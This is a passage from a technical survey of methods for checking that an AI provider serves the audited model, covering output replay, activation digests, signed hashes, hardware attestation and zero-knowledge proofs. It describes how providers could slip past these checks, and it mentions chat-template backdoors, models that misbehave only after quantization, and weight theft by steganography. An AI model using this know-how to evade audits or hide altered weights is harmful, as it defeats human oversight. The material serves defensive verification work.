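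Computers store such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. With 16-bit arithmetic, the verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. Honest runs across different processors and attention software had at most 28 differing exponents. When the provider and the verifier used different models, at least 125 differed. Hidden system prompts changed at least 67, even one that only told the model to always praise tacos. TOPLOC can therefore detect case E, the same weights under a different hidden prompt, as long as the verifier uses the declared prompt.

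Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests, but they acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect and that 8-bit arithmetic differs from 16-bit by only a small margin. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a project that trained a model on computers owned by untrusted contributors. Validators could check the work up to 100 times faster than the contributors produced it. They rewarded valid batches and penalized invalid ones, and contributors couldn't know which batches the validators would check.

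Karvonen and colleagues compress the hidden state with a random projection instead, in a method called Activation-DiFR. The provider and the verifier generate the same random matrix $P$, with far fewer rows than the hidden state has coordinates. If their hidden states are $a$ and $\hat a$, they compare

$$d=\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert_2.$$

A random projection roughly preserves distances, so a few numbers per token can be enough.

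Some of these digests change under a change of basis, even though the model still computes the same function. A digest of the model's output probabilities stays the same, apart from rounding, because equivalent models have the same probabilities. A digest of raw logits may change because of the freedom in softmax described earlier. A digest of the hidden state is unaffected by changes inside a layer, such as reordered neurons, but it changes if the provider rotates or reorders the coordinates of the hidden state itself. For example, if $P$ is the single row (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (3, −4) gives −1.4. If the provider swaps the two coordinates throughout the model, the hidden state becomes (−4, 3), which gives 0. TOPLOC has the same weakness because it records the positions of the largest values.

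The auditor could avoid a false alarm by applying the provider's recorded rotation to the reference copy before comparing. Another option is to build the digest from inner products between the hidden states of different tokens, as in CKA, because rotation leaves them unchanged.

A more serious limitation, which Karvonen and colleagues point out, is that activation digests show that the audited model would produce these activations when reading the text, but not that it wrote the text.

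### Replaying an answer with its sampling seed

To check who wrote the text, the verifier has to reproduce the choice of tokens. This choice is usually random, but the random numbers come from a starting value, the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can generate them again. In vLLM, for example, the software adds random noise $g_i$ to the logit $\ell_i$ of each possible token $i$,

$$z_i=\ell_i+T\,g_i,$$

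and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature $T$ sets how much the noise matters. Karvonen and colleagues use this in Token-DiFR, which works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The provider generates the answer and records the full prompt, the seed and the answer.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer into the reference copy in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position.
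4. The verifier regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token $\hat t$ with the highest total at each position.
5. If the provider's token is $t^*$, the score for that position is $z_{\hat t}-z_{t^*}$, up to a fixed maximum.
6. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the scores of runs known to be honest.

Suppose $T=1$, the reference copy gives "yes" a logit of 2.0 and "no" 1.5, and the noise is 0.1 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider would answer "no" and score 0. If the provider answers "yes", the score is 0.3. Rounding could reverse the order of two tokens with totals of 2.400 and 2.401, but the score would be only about 0.001.

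One different token can make the rest of an answer diverge, a problem that *IMMACULATE* (2026) also describes. The single pass in step 3 avoids this because Token-DiFR's reference copy always continues from the provider's own tokens, so one mismatch doesn't cause others. The single pass is also fast, because models often process existing text three to five times faster than they generate new text.

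Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows the AUC for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B. AUC is the chance that a random batch of tokens from the altered setup scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures in brackets use only thresholds that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches. The "8-bit cache" column is for a milder change, in which the provider quantizes only the stored keys and values of earlier tokens.

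| Check | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | 0.9993 (0.9768) | 0.9218 (0.5866) |
| Token-DiFR, 3,000 tokens | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 0.9976 (0.9302) |
| Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | 0.9997 (0.9854) | 0.9507 (0.5706) |
| Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 1.0000 (0.9984) |

Both methods exceed 0.999 for 4-bit weights, Token-DiFR within 300 tokens and Activation-DiFR within 2. They are much less sensitive to the 8-bit cache at these lengths, especially when false alarms must be rare. Karvonen and colleagues also report that Token-DiFR can detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the statistical tests of answers could not do reliably.

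This is a large improvement for case D, in which another model answers some of the requests. A 4-bit substitute can be recognized from a single 300-token answer, so the auditor doesn't have to detect a small shift in the average of all answers. If each of the substitute's answers is recognizable, about 300 random replays should be enough to catch a substitute that handles only 1% of requests. The auditor can choose which answers to replay from ordinary traffic after the provider has sent them, so the provider can't treat the audited requests differently.

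At temperature zero the sampling noise disappears, so a customer can check an open model without knowing the seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the audited model only for requests at temperature zero, so Karvonen and colleagues say checking normal use requires access to the sampling procedure and the seeds.

### Checking parts of the computation

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that doesn't require running the whole model again. The provider sends the verifier a commitment to the numbers that passed between the layers while the model generated the answer. The verifier chooses which layers to check only after receiving this commitment. The provider then reveals the requested numbers with proofs that they match the commitment, and the verifier recomputes them from each layer's inputs and weights.

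For LLaMA2-13B, where an answer took about 10 seconds, this added 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% for the verifier, who needed no graphics processor. It detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. TOPLOC did worse here than in Ong and colleagues' tests, partly because Baser and colleagues designed some attacks to leave the final hidden state almost unchanged.

The choice of layers matters if the provider knows the verifier's rule. When the verifier always checked the most influential layers, every attack by such a provider went undetected, but only 3.98% changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 19.82% of attacks went undetected, and 10.62% both went undetected and changed the output. The scheme can't detect deviations within its numerical tolerance, and it needs a trusted party to set up the cryptography. The verifier also needs the audited weights,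 whereas the cryptographic proofs in a later section work without a reference copy.

A provider may refuse to give its weights to any verifier. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by moving the replay to the provider's side. During normal operation, the provider hashes the numbers that pass between blocks of layers. The client later selects a block, and a protected area of the provider's processor recomputes it and reports whether the results match. The client never sees the weights but has to trust the hardware.

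### What replay depends on

A successful replay shows that the audited model could have produced the recorded answer from the recorded prompt and seed. For this to be evidence about the deployed model, a trusted party must hold the audited weights and know the provider's sampling procedure. The record must also contain the full prompt, including any system prompt and earlier conversation. If the record leaves out a hidden prompt, the reference copy will compute different probabilities and the replay is likely to fail.

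The provider shouldn't be free to choose the seed after seeing the prompt, because it could try many seeds and keep the answer it likes best. Karvonen and colleagues suggest letting customers set the seed.

Some honest providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Token-DiFR can in principle handle this if the provider records how it arrived at each token, but Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested this case.

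The recorded answers must also be the ones that users received. Otherwise, a provider could record answers from the audited model and send users something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would give the verifier hashes of the traffic, but not the traffic itself, and the verifier could later challenge the provider to reproduce any of it. More simply, an auditor could use ordinary accounts and compare the answers with the provider's records.

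### What a provider can change within the tolerance

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freedom a tolerance leaves an attacker who controls the computers that run a model and wants to steal its weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. In the paper's design, a trusted server records every prompt, seed and answer, and a separate server replays a secret random sample.

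An answer can carry hidden information only where the replay would accept more than one token. This was true of about 2% of tokens, where rounding could change which token was chosen. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate under 1%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing the weights of a one-terabyte model by hiding them in answers would take over 200 days instead of about one.

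A provider under audit could use the same freedom to influence its answers. A 500-token answer has about 10 branching points. If each allows two tokens, the provider can choose among up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ versions that would all pass. This is a rough estimate, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that some prompts may have more branching points.

Which changes the check catches depends largely on who sets the tolerance. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that one common software library deviated from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so they excluded the library from their main definition of honest variation. They suggest that, in practice, a verifier could measure the effect of an 8-bit cache and accept any deviation up to that size. A dishonest provider could then pass the check after making any other change that affects the score as little, such as slight fine-tuning.

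Averaging can also hide a change that affects only a few tokens. In one test, the software picked at random between the model's two most likely tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal this, but a score that counted only the largest deviations detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. For case C, the copy that refuses less, an auditor could separately score the requests that the model ought to refuse, so that thousands of harmless ones don't dilute the result.

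Cankaya's exact replay allows no numerical tolerance, so a single wrong bit fails the check. It would also be practical for a sample of requests. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 requests a day, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about 3 server CPUs, or at least 30 with the overhead of imitating another processor's rounding. If a provider misreported 0.1% of its answers, a sample of this size would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported answer.

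## File hashes, signatures and hardware attestation

The methods so far compare the audited model with whatever model the provider runs. An auditor can avoid much of this work by verifying that the provider answers users with the exact file that was audited, because nobody then has to decide whether two different sets of weights are equivalent. Case C, the copy that refuses less, would fail this check because changing even one weight changes the file's hash.

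The evidence forms a chain:

1. The auditor hashes the files it examined.
2. The auditor signs the hash.
3. The provider converts the files for serving, and somebody checks the conversion.
4. A protected chip measures what it loads.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties each answer to this measurement.

### Hashing and signing the audited files

Besides its weights, a model usually includes configuration files, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and often a chat template that puts each message into the format the model expects. An auditor who hashes only the weights can miss a harmful change, since researchers have hidden backdoors in chat templates without changing the weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends listing a hash for every file in a manifest and signing the whole manifest once.

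The auditor signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a new signature requires the private key. Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, so many software developers use Sigstore, a signing system that *Sentry* (2025) describes. The signer logs in with an existing online identity and receives a short-lived certificate, which limits the damage if somebody steals the key. A public log records the signature.

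CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it, and that it has a certain property, such as a test score. An audit finding is the third kind. A valid signature shows that the named signer vouched for the finding and for these exact files. It doesn't show that the finding is true, so users still have to decide whether to trust the signer. It also doesn't show which files the provider runs.

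NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using an open format called OpenSSF Model Signing. However, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to arrange for the signatures to be checked when their servers download a model. Size is another obstacle, because the largest models exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to hash such models at every stage of their development, and proposes using graphics processors (GPUs) instead.

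### Repeating the conversion

Providers often don't serve the file that the auditor examined. They may change its format, split the weights across processors, quantize them or apply a legitimate change of basis, as described earlier, and each of these steps changes the hash. CoSAI recommends signing the model again after every step, but the new signature shows only that the provider vouches for the result, and a dishonest provider can sign an altered model too.

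The remedy, as suggested earlier for changes of basis, is to make the conversion repeatable. The provider records every input and setting, and the auditor reruns the steps on the audited weights and compares the hashes. Software developers have long done this with ordinary programs. In the Linux distribution Debian, more than 96% of packages come out identical when rebuilt in a different environment.

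Models are far behind. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2026. GGUF is a format for running models, usually quantized, on one's own computer. Of the 198 repositories with usable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. This was partly inevitable, because the format has no field for the compiler and its settings. Nineteen of the accompanying descriptions did name the software release.

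Compiler settings can change the quantized weights because they affect rounding. To quantize a block of weights, the software tries several scale factors and keeps the one with the smallest error. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, on a computer that keeps three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The merged operation subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0001. If two scale factors are almost equally good, a difference this small can change which one the software picks, and the whole block may then contain different numbers.

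Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, starting from each publisher's own high-precision version. Using only the descriptions, they reproduced one. They then added two missing facts: whether the compiler merged these operations, and which number format the publisher had used for each matrix. A file labelled as 4-bit may keep some matrices at 5, 6, 8 or even 32 bits. With these facts, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the kind in most servers, and five matched on an Arm processor. In two of the three Arm failures, the stored bytes differed but represented the same numbers, so the mismatch was harmless. The file that failed on x86 came from an older software release, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

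The publishers had also used calibration data, which tell the software which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one such file from the same text and the same model. All 186 of its entries came out slightly different, typically by about 0.005%. That was enough to change 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers, called tensors, in the quantized model. A provider therefore has to supply the calibration file itself, and its signed record should contain:

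- the hash of the original weights
- the number format of every matrix
- the hash of the calibration file
- the software release, compiler settings and type of processor
- the tokenizer, chat template and other files that aren't weights.

Such a record has little downside. Telling the compiler not to merge operations made the tested 4-bit files identical on both types of processor, except for the older release's unknown original. Perplexity rose only from 10.744 to 10.750, within the measurement error. But these tests covered only llama.cpp, which quantizes on CPUs. Liu and Tsai didn't test GPU-based methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, and suspect that some of them can't be repeated exactly.

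Rerunning only part of the conversion is unreliable. If a provider has altered $m$ of a file's $N$ blocks and the auditor recomputes $k$ blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding an altered block is at most $km/N$. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If ten are altered, recomputing 1% of the file has about a 10% chance of finding at least one.

Audit findings also may not hold after a faithful conversion, as Zhang and Chu's fairness audits suggest. More worryingly, researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, even when nobody tampers with the conversion and the rebuilt hash would match. The safest course is for the auditor to examine the converted file as well, and to treat the repeatable conversion as evidence of where that file came from.

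### How a chip can vouch for what it loaded

Even if the right file is on the provider's disk, another one may be in memory. The provider's administrators control the operating system and can make ordinary software report any hash they like. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to take this control away from them. The processor isolates the TEE from all other software on the computer, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the administrators don't have. Current designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can protect a whole virtual machine.

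Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check what is running inside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes its initial code and settings. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
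3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key.
4. The verifier traces the signature back to the chip maker, checks the nonce and compares the measurement with an approved value.

If everything matches, the verifier has evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software. This assumes that the isolation works, that the signing keys are still secret, and that somebody competent examined the software before approving it. That examination is necessary because a program that swaps models also has a valid measurement.

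Large models need GPUs, which have their own attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that this attestation can show that a device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU of a certain generation and that its protected mode is on. It doesn't identify the model, so that evidence has to come from the software in the protected virtual machine, which sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted link. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek call this virtual machine the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's scheme, so the GPU's report proves little if the main processor fails to protect the virtual machine.

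Ordinary attestation checks only the installed software. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that it gives no guarantee about what the device computes afterwards. A stronger form, proof of execution, adds a signed statement that a particular function ran to completion on a particular input and produced a particular output.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply this idea to both the audit and the later use of the model. Their design is for a provider that won't reveal its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its test questions. Each checks the TEE's attestation and then sends its files in encrypted form. The process has up to three stages:

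1. **Preparation (optional).** A TEE loads the original weights, quantizes them and signs a statement with the hashes of both versions.
2. **Audit.** A TEE runs the audit code on the audit data and the model. It signs a statement that binds the result to the hashes of the weights, the code and the data, and a public log stores the statement.
3. **Use.** A TEE loads the provider's weights and shuts down if their hash differs from the expected one. For every prompt, it signs a statement that contains the hash of the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

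All three hashes in the audit statement are necessary. Without the hash of the data, for example, a provider could drop the hardest questions and present the score as the result of the full test. The first stage is useful when the auditor can't rerun a conversion because the original weights are secret.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest auditing a quantized copy in a small TEE and then deploying the original, with the attested conversion as evidence that the audit is a valid approximation. This goes too far, because the signed statement shows how the two files are related but not whether they behave alike on the audited property, which has to be tested.

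The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE without GPU access. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic requests.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
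| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit model | 202.00 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference and about twice as much as the same work on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Their prices support the second figure, but 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU ($2.61 to $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of this gap comes from running without a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary processor, and its price doubled because it needed a larger rented machine.

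Newer hardware has largely removed this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with the protection switched on and off. Well-configured services lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, although standard software settings could reduce it by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but they ran both tests on the same server, and others have found similarly small losses. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a loss of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Neither result shows whether the protection holds, which Asad and Grunseid explicitly assumed.

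### A commercial service that attests its weights

Tinfoil runs models in TEEs for paying customers. According to the company's own account, *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026), it had to solve a timing problem. The hardware takes its measurement when the machine starts, but the weights are too large to include in the start-up software and are loaded from disk later.

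Tinfoil divides the model's files into blocks of 4 kilobytes, hashes each block, and then hashes groups of hashes until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash, the root, is 32 bytes long however large the model is. The company puts the root hash into the machine's start-up settings, which the hardware measures. dm-verity, a standard part of Linux, then checks every block against the root hash as the machine reads it. If a block doesn't match, the read fails and the model doesn't load. The attestation therefore covers weights that the machine hasn't read yet.

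Checking the weights against a hash tree as they are read from disk is stronger than checking a signature once after download, because somebody who controls the server could alter the disk after the signature check. According to Tinfoil, the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files, and loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the check adds no further delay.

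For a public model, anyone can download the same version, run Tinfoil's open-source tool and compare the root hashes. Customers of a private model can check whether the hash has changed, but not which model it belongs to. An auditor could supply that information by computing the root hash from the audited files and publishing it with the findings.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed four vendors and found that the infrastructure for hardware-attested inference exists, but that the major vendors don't yet offer it through their model services. Ansari rates hardware-attested inference as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years of integration work.

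### Requests and components outside the measurement

An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. In case D, where another model answers some requests, a provider could run the audited model on attested servers and the substitute on ordinary ones. An auditor who connects to an attested server learns nothing about requests sent elsewhere. The check works only if each user's software requires an attestation before continuing and encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machine can read it. People who use the service through an ordinary web page usually don't have such software.

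Even a user who performs every check correctly depends on the link between the attestation and the encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into seven ways of making this link. With all seven, a user could verify a legitimate server while communicating with a compromised one. The problem affected products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

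Case E, the same weights under a different hidden prompt, passes any check that covers only the weights. Measuring the serving software may not catch it either, because the software might read the system prompt from an unmeasured file that the provider could change at any time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that includes the system prompt in the signed statement, along with the model's hash, the input and the output. Filters and routers need checking too. If a filter rewrites answers inside the TEE, the auditor has to examine its code and rules. If a router outside the TEE chooses between models, the user needs a statement for each answer to know which model produced it.

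### Trust in the chip maker

With attestation, users no longer have to take the provider's word for what it runs, but they do have to trust the company that made the chip. That company controls the keys behind every attestation and writes the firmware, the built-in software that enforces the isolation. Firmware has bugs, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one that could let a server's administrator compromise the integrity of a protected machine. AMD provided or planned fixes, but a fix protects users only if the provider installs it. Verifiers should therefore check the firmware version and reject machines with known flaws.

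Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with physical access to a server can break the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers the most recent example. Both companies have mainly responded that they never promised to prevent such attacks. Intel reaffirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that they are out of scope. AMD said the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fixes. In December 2025, AMD did release fixes for a different flaw that requires physical access, but noted in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that this flaw was also outside its threat model.

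That exclusion may be reasonable for a bank that rents a cloud server and worries about hackers, but it is a serious problem for an audit, because a provider that owns its data centre has physical access to every machine in it. Schnabl and colleagues say their design should resist physical attackers because the hardware encrypts the memory. Intel's and AMD's statements don't support this for their own chips, which Schnabl and colleagues propose as alternatives to Amazon's.

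Renting the machines from an independent cloud company would keep the provider's staff away from the hardware, but users would then have to trust the cloud company not to cooperate with the provider. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on chips from several makers, so that a verifier can choose which attestations to believe. If the verifier requires all of them to agree, a dishonest provider has to defeat every chip design. But each chip also holds a copy of the weights and the test questions, and a flaw in any design could reveal both. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct without a trusted chip, but they require far more computing power.

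## Cryptographic proofs that committed weights produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a provider show that a particular secret set of weights produced an answer. The user needs neither a reference copy of the model nor a trusted chip. In outline, it works as follows:

1. At the audit, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. Later, a user sends a request $x$, and the provider returns an answer $y$ with a proof.
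3. The user's software checks the proof against $x$, $y$ and the commitment, and rejects the answer if the check fails.

The commitment $c=\mathrm{Commit}(W;\rho)$ combines the weights $W$ with a secret random number $\rho$, which keeps the weights hidden.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual requirements for the proof. Soundness means a provider has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted, even if it ignores the protocol's rules. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

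According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a verifier learns only that some weights consistent with the commitment turn $x$ into $y$. The verifier doesn't learn whether those weights are safe, whether anyone has audited them, or which model produced any answer that came without a proof.

### How a short proof can cover a long computation

Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a whole product at once with a random test. Suppose the committed matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the provider claims that multiplying it by the input (4, 5) gives (13, 14). The correct second entry is 15. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and combines the claimed entries to get $3\times13+7\times14=137$. Combining the rows of the matrix the same way gives (6, 24), and multiplying this by the input gives $6\times4+24\times5=144$. The totals differ, so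 the claim is false. If the random numbers come from a range of about $2^{64}$ values, a wrong claim passes with a probability of about one in $2^{64}$.

In a real proof, the provider commits to the numbers before it knows the random values, and it hides the weights with random masks. It usually gets the random values by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can produce the proof without a verifier present.

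Functions such as softmax need another technique because they involve more than addition and multiplication. Wang uses tables of 65,536 precomputed values, and the provider proves that each result it used appears in the right table.

### Equivalent weights need a new commitment

Symmetries don't cause a problem here, because nobody compares weight files. Suppose the provider has committed to the two-neuron network $f$ from earlier but serves its reordered, rescaled version $g$. In exact arithmetic both give 11 at $x=2$, so the provider can still prove the answer with the weights of $f$. It can't use the weights of $g$ in the proof, because they are a different list of numbers from the one it committed to. To use them, it would have to publish a new commitment, and the auditor would have to connect it to the old one, for instance by checking the provider's record of the reordering and scale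 factors.

A quantized copy (case B) or a copy that refuses less (case C) will often give answers that the committed weights would not, and the provider cannot produce a valid proof for those answers. Where the answers agree, the user has received the committed model's answer anyway. In case D, where another model answers some requests, the proofs protect only users who insist on them. The proofs can detect case E, the same weights under a different hidden prompt, only if the commitment covers the prompt as well as the weights.

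### What full proofs cost

In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented ZkAudit, which lets a provider commit to its weights and training data and then prove the result of an audit without revealing either. Language models were harder to handle. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the early results. ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processor cores to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81.3 million weights. zkLLM, also from 2024, took 803 seconds on a graphics processor for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights.

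Wang's NanoZK divides a model into layers and proves each one separately, so that several machines can share the work. Commitments at the boundaries prevent the provider from giving a layer different numbers from those the previous layer produced. The proofs are small, at roughly 83 kilobytes for 12 layers, but Wang's measurements cover only sizes far below that of a useful language model. The largest complete block (attention and feed-forward network) had a width of 128, meaning 128 coordinates in the hidden state, and took 94.2 seconds on an ordinary processor. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with a width of 768.

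For a model of that size, Wang projects 68 seconds per block with a graphics processor, or about 14 minutes in total. This looks optimistic, because Wang measured 184 seconds for attention alone at width 256 and assumes the time grows with the square of the width, which gives about 1,660 seconds at width 768. A graphics processor 15 to 30 times faster, as Wang also assumes, would reduce that to between 55 and 111 seconds, but the projection includes only 25 seconds for attention. Checking the proofs would take about 6 minutes on a single processor thread, far longer than running GPT-2 itself, so at this scale the method protects the provider's secrets without saving the verifier time.

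Song reports that FlashProve, another system from 2026, produced proofs for a much larger model, with 400 billion weights. Its proving time per graphics processor was about 72 times the time an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt.

### The proof may cover a fixed-point stand-in

All these systems prove computations in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers. To multiply 0.37 by 1.25, for example, they might store the numbers as 37 and 125 hundredths, multiply them to get 4,625 ten-thousandths, and round the result to 46 hundredths. Providers normally run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently.

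Song objects that such a proof covers a fixed-point stand-in for the model rather than the model that runs. The two can choose different tokens on long texts or when two candidate tokens are almost tied, and an honest provider then can't prove the answer it gave. Song cites a system called SLP, whose fixed-point model chose the same most probable token as a 32-bit version only about 85% of the time. A provider could serve the fixed-point version itself, but *IMMACULATE* points out that whole-number arithmetic is inefficient on modern graphics processors.

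For an auditor, the version of the model that the proofs cover is in effect another quantized copy, with the same risk for findings that have a narrow margin. It can be very close to the original on average. For example, Wang's tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001 on three models and two collections of text. But a few tokens can change even when the average is this stable, so the auditor should examine the version that the proofs cover.

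FlashProve-Next, which Song released in November 2026, avoids the stand-in. The provider runs its model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and records each operation's inputs and outputs. For each operation, the proof calculates the expected output from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output differs from it by no more than the largest rounding error that correctly running the operation on those inputs could produce. Each check starts from recorded numbers, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

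None of the 392,928 honest operations on two small models fell outside the tolerance. That result required changing a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to make its arithmetic more precise. With the default, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix multiplication were out of tolerance, so an honest provider would have failed the check. The change reduced serving speed by 1.2% to 2.7%.

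### Spot checks along a random path

Another way to reduce the overhead is to check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every activation it computed for a request. The verifier then follows a random path from the output back to the input. At each neuron on the path, the provider reveals the incoming weights and activations, and the verifier recomputes the neuron's value.

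In the network $f$ at $x=2$, the neurons have activations of 3 and 2, and the output is $3\times3+1\times2=11$. Suppose a provider wants to claim an output of 12 and changes the second activation from 2 to 3. The claimed output now matches the activations, since $3\times3+1\times3=12$. The verifier then picks one of the two neurons to check. It detects the change only if it picks the second, where it finds that $\mathrm{ReLU}(4-2)$ is 2, not 3.

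In general, checking one path detects a single altered neuron in a layer of $N$ neurons with probability at most $1/N$. Llama-2-7B's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so detecting one altered value with 95% probability would require checking at least about 12,300 paths.

Anchuri and colleagues therefore claim protection only against a provider that runs a substantially different model. Their check distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat-tuned version on every path they tested, although they used only 25 texts. Several attempts to forge matching activations also failed. They leave open whether a provider could forge an arbitrary answer, and how the rounding in quantized models would affect the check. The method isn't zero-knowledge, because it reveals the weights and activations along the path. Anchuri and colleagues suggest covering just the path with a zero-knowledge proof.

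On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an answer from Llama-2-7B, while committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, about 1/67,000 as long.

### Proving a random sample of answers

*IMMACULATE* describes a system that saves effort by auditing only a few requests. The provider commits to the logits behind every answer when it sends the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The proof shows how far the logits are from the committed model's at each token. They don't have to match exactly, but the auditor flags the answer if too many of these distances are large.

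With an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the check flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions of four models, depending on the model and the questions. It flagged 42% to 99% of answers from smaller substitutes. Even a low detection rate is enough if the auditor checks many answers. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check flags 1% of the dishonest answers, a 95% chance of at least one detection requires

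$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.1\times0.01)}\approx3{,}000$$

audited requests. If the provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the number rises to about 30,000. *IMMACULATE* assumes cheating on at least 10% of requests because a provider that cheats less saves little money. That is reasonable for a provider that wants to cut costs, but one that changes only its answers to dangerous requests could stay far below 10%.

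The prototype slowed ordinary service by at most 1%. Its "proof" was a calculation inside a trusted execution environment, so it relied on hardware attestation instead of a zero-knowledge proof. The calculation took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, and a zero-knowledge version would take more computation.

### What FlashProve-Next proves and leaves unproved

FlashProve-Next checks a random sample of the work behind a single answer. Its commitment covers the weights, their number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for picking tokens. After answering, the provider commits to its record of the computation, and a hash of that commitment determines which parts the provider has to prove.

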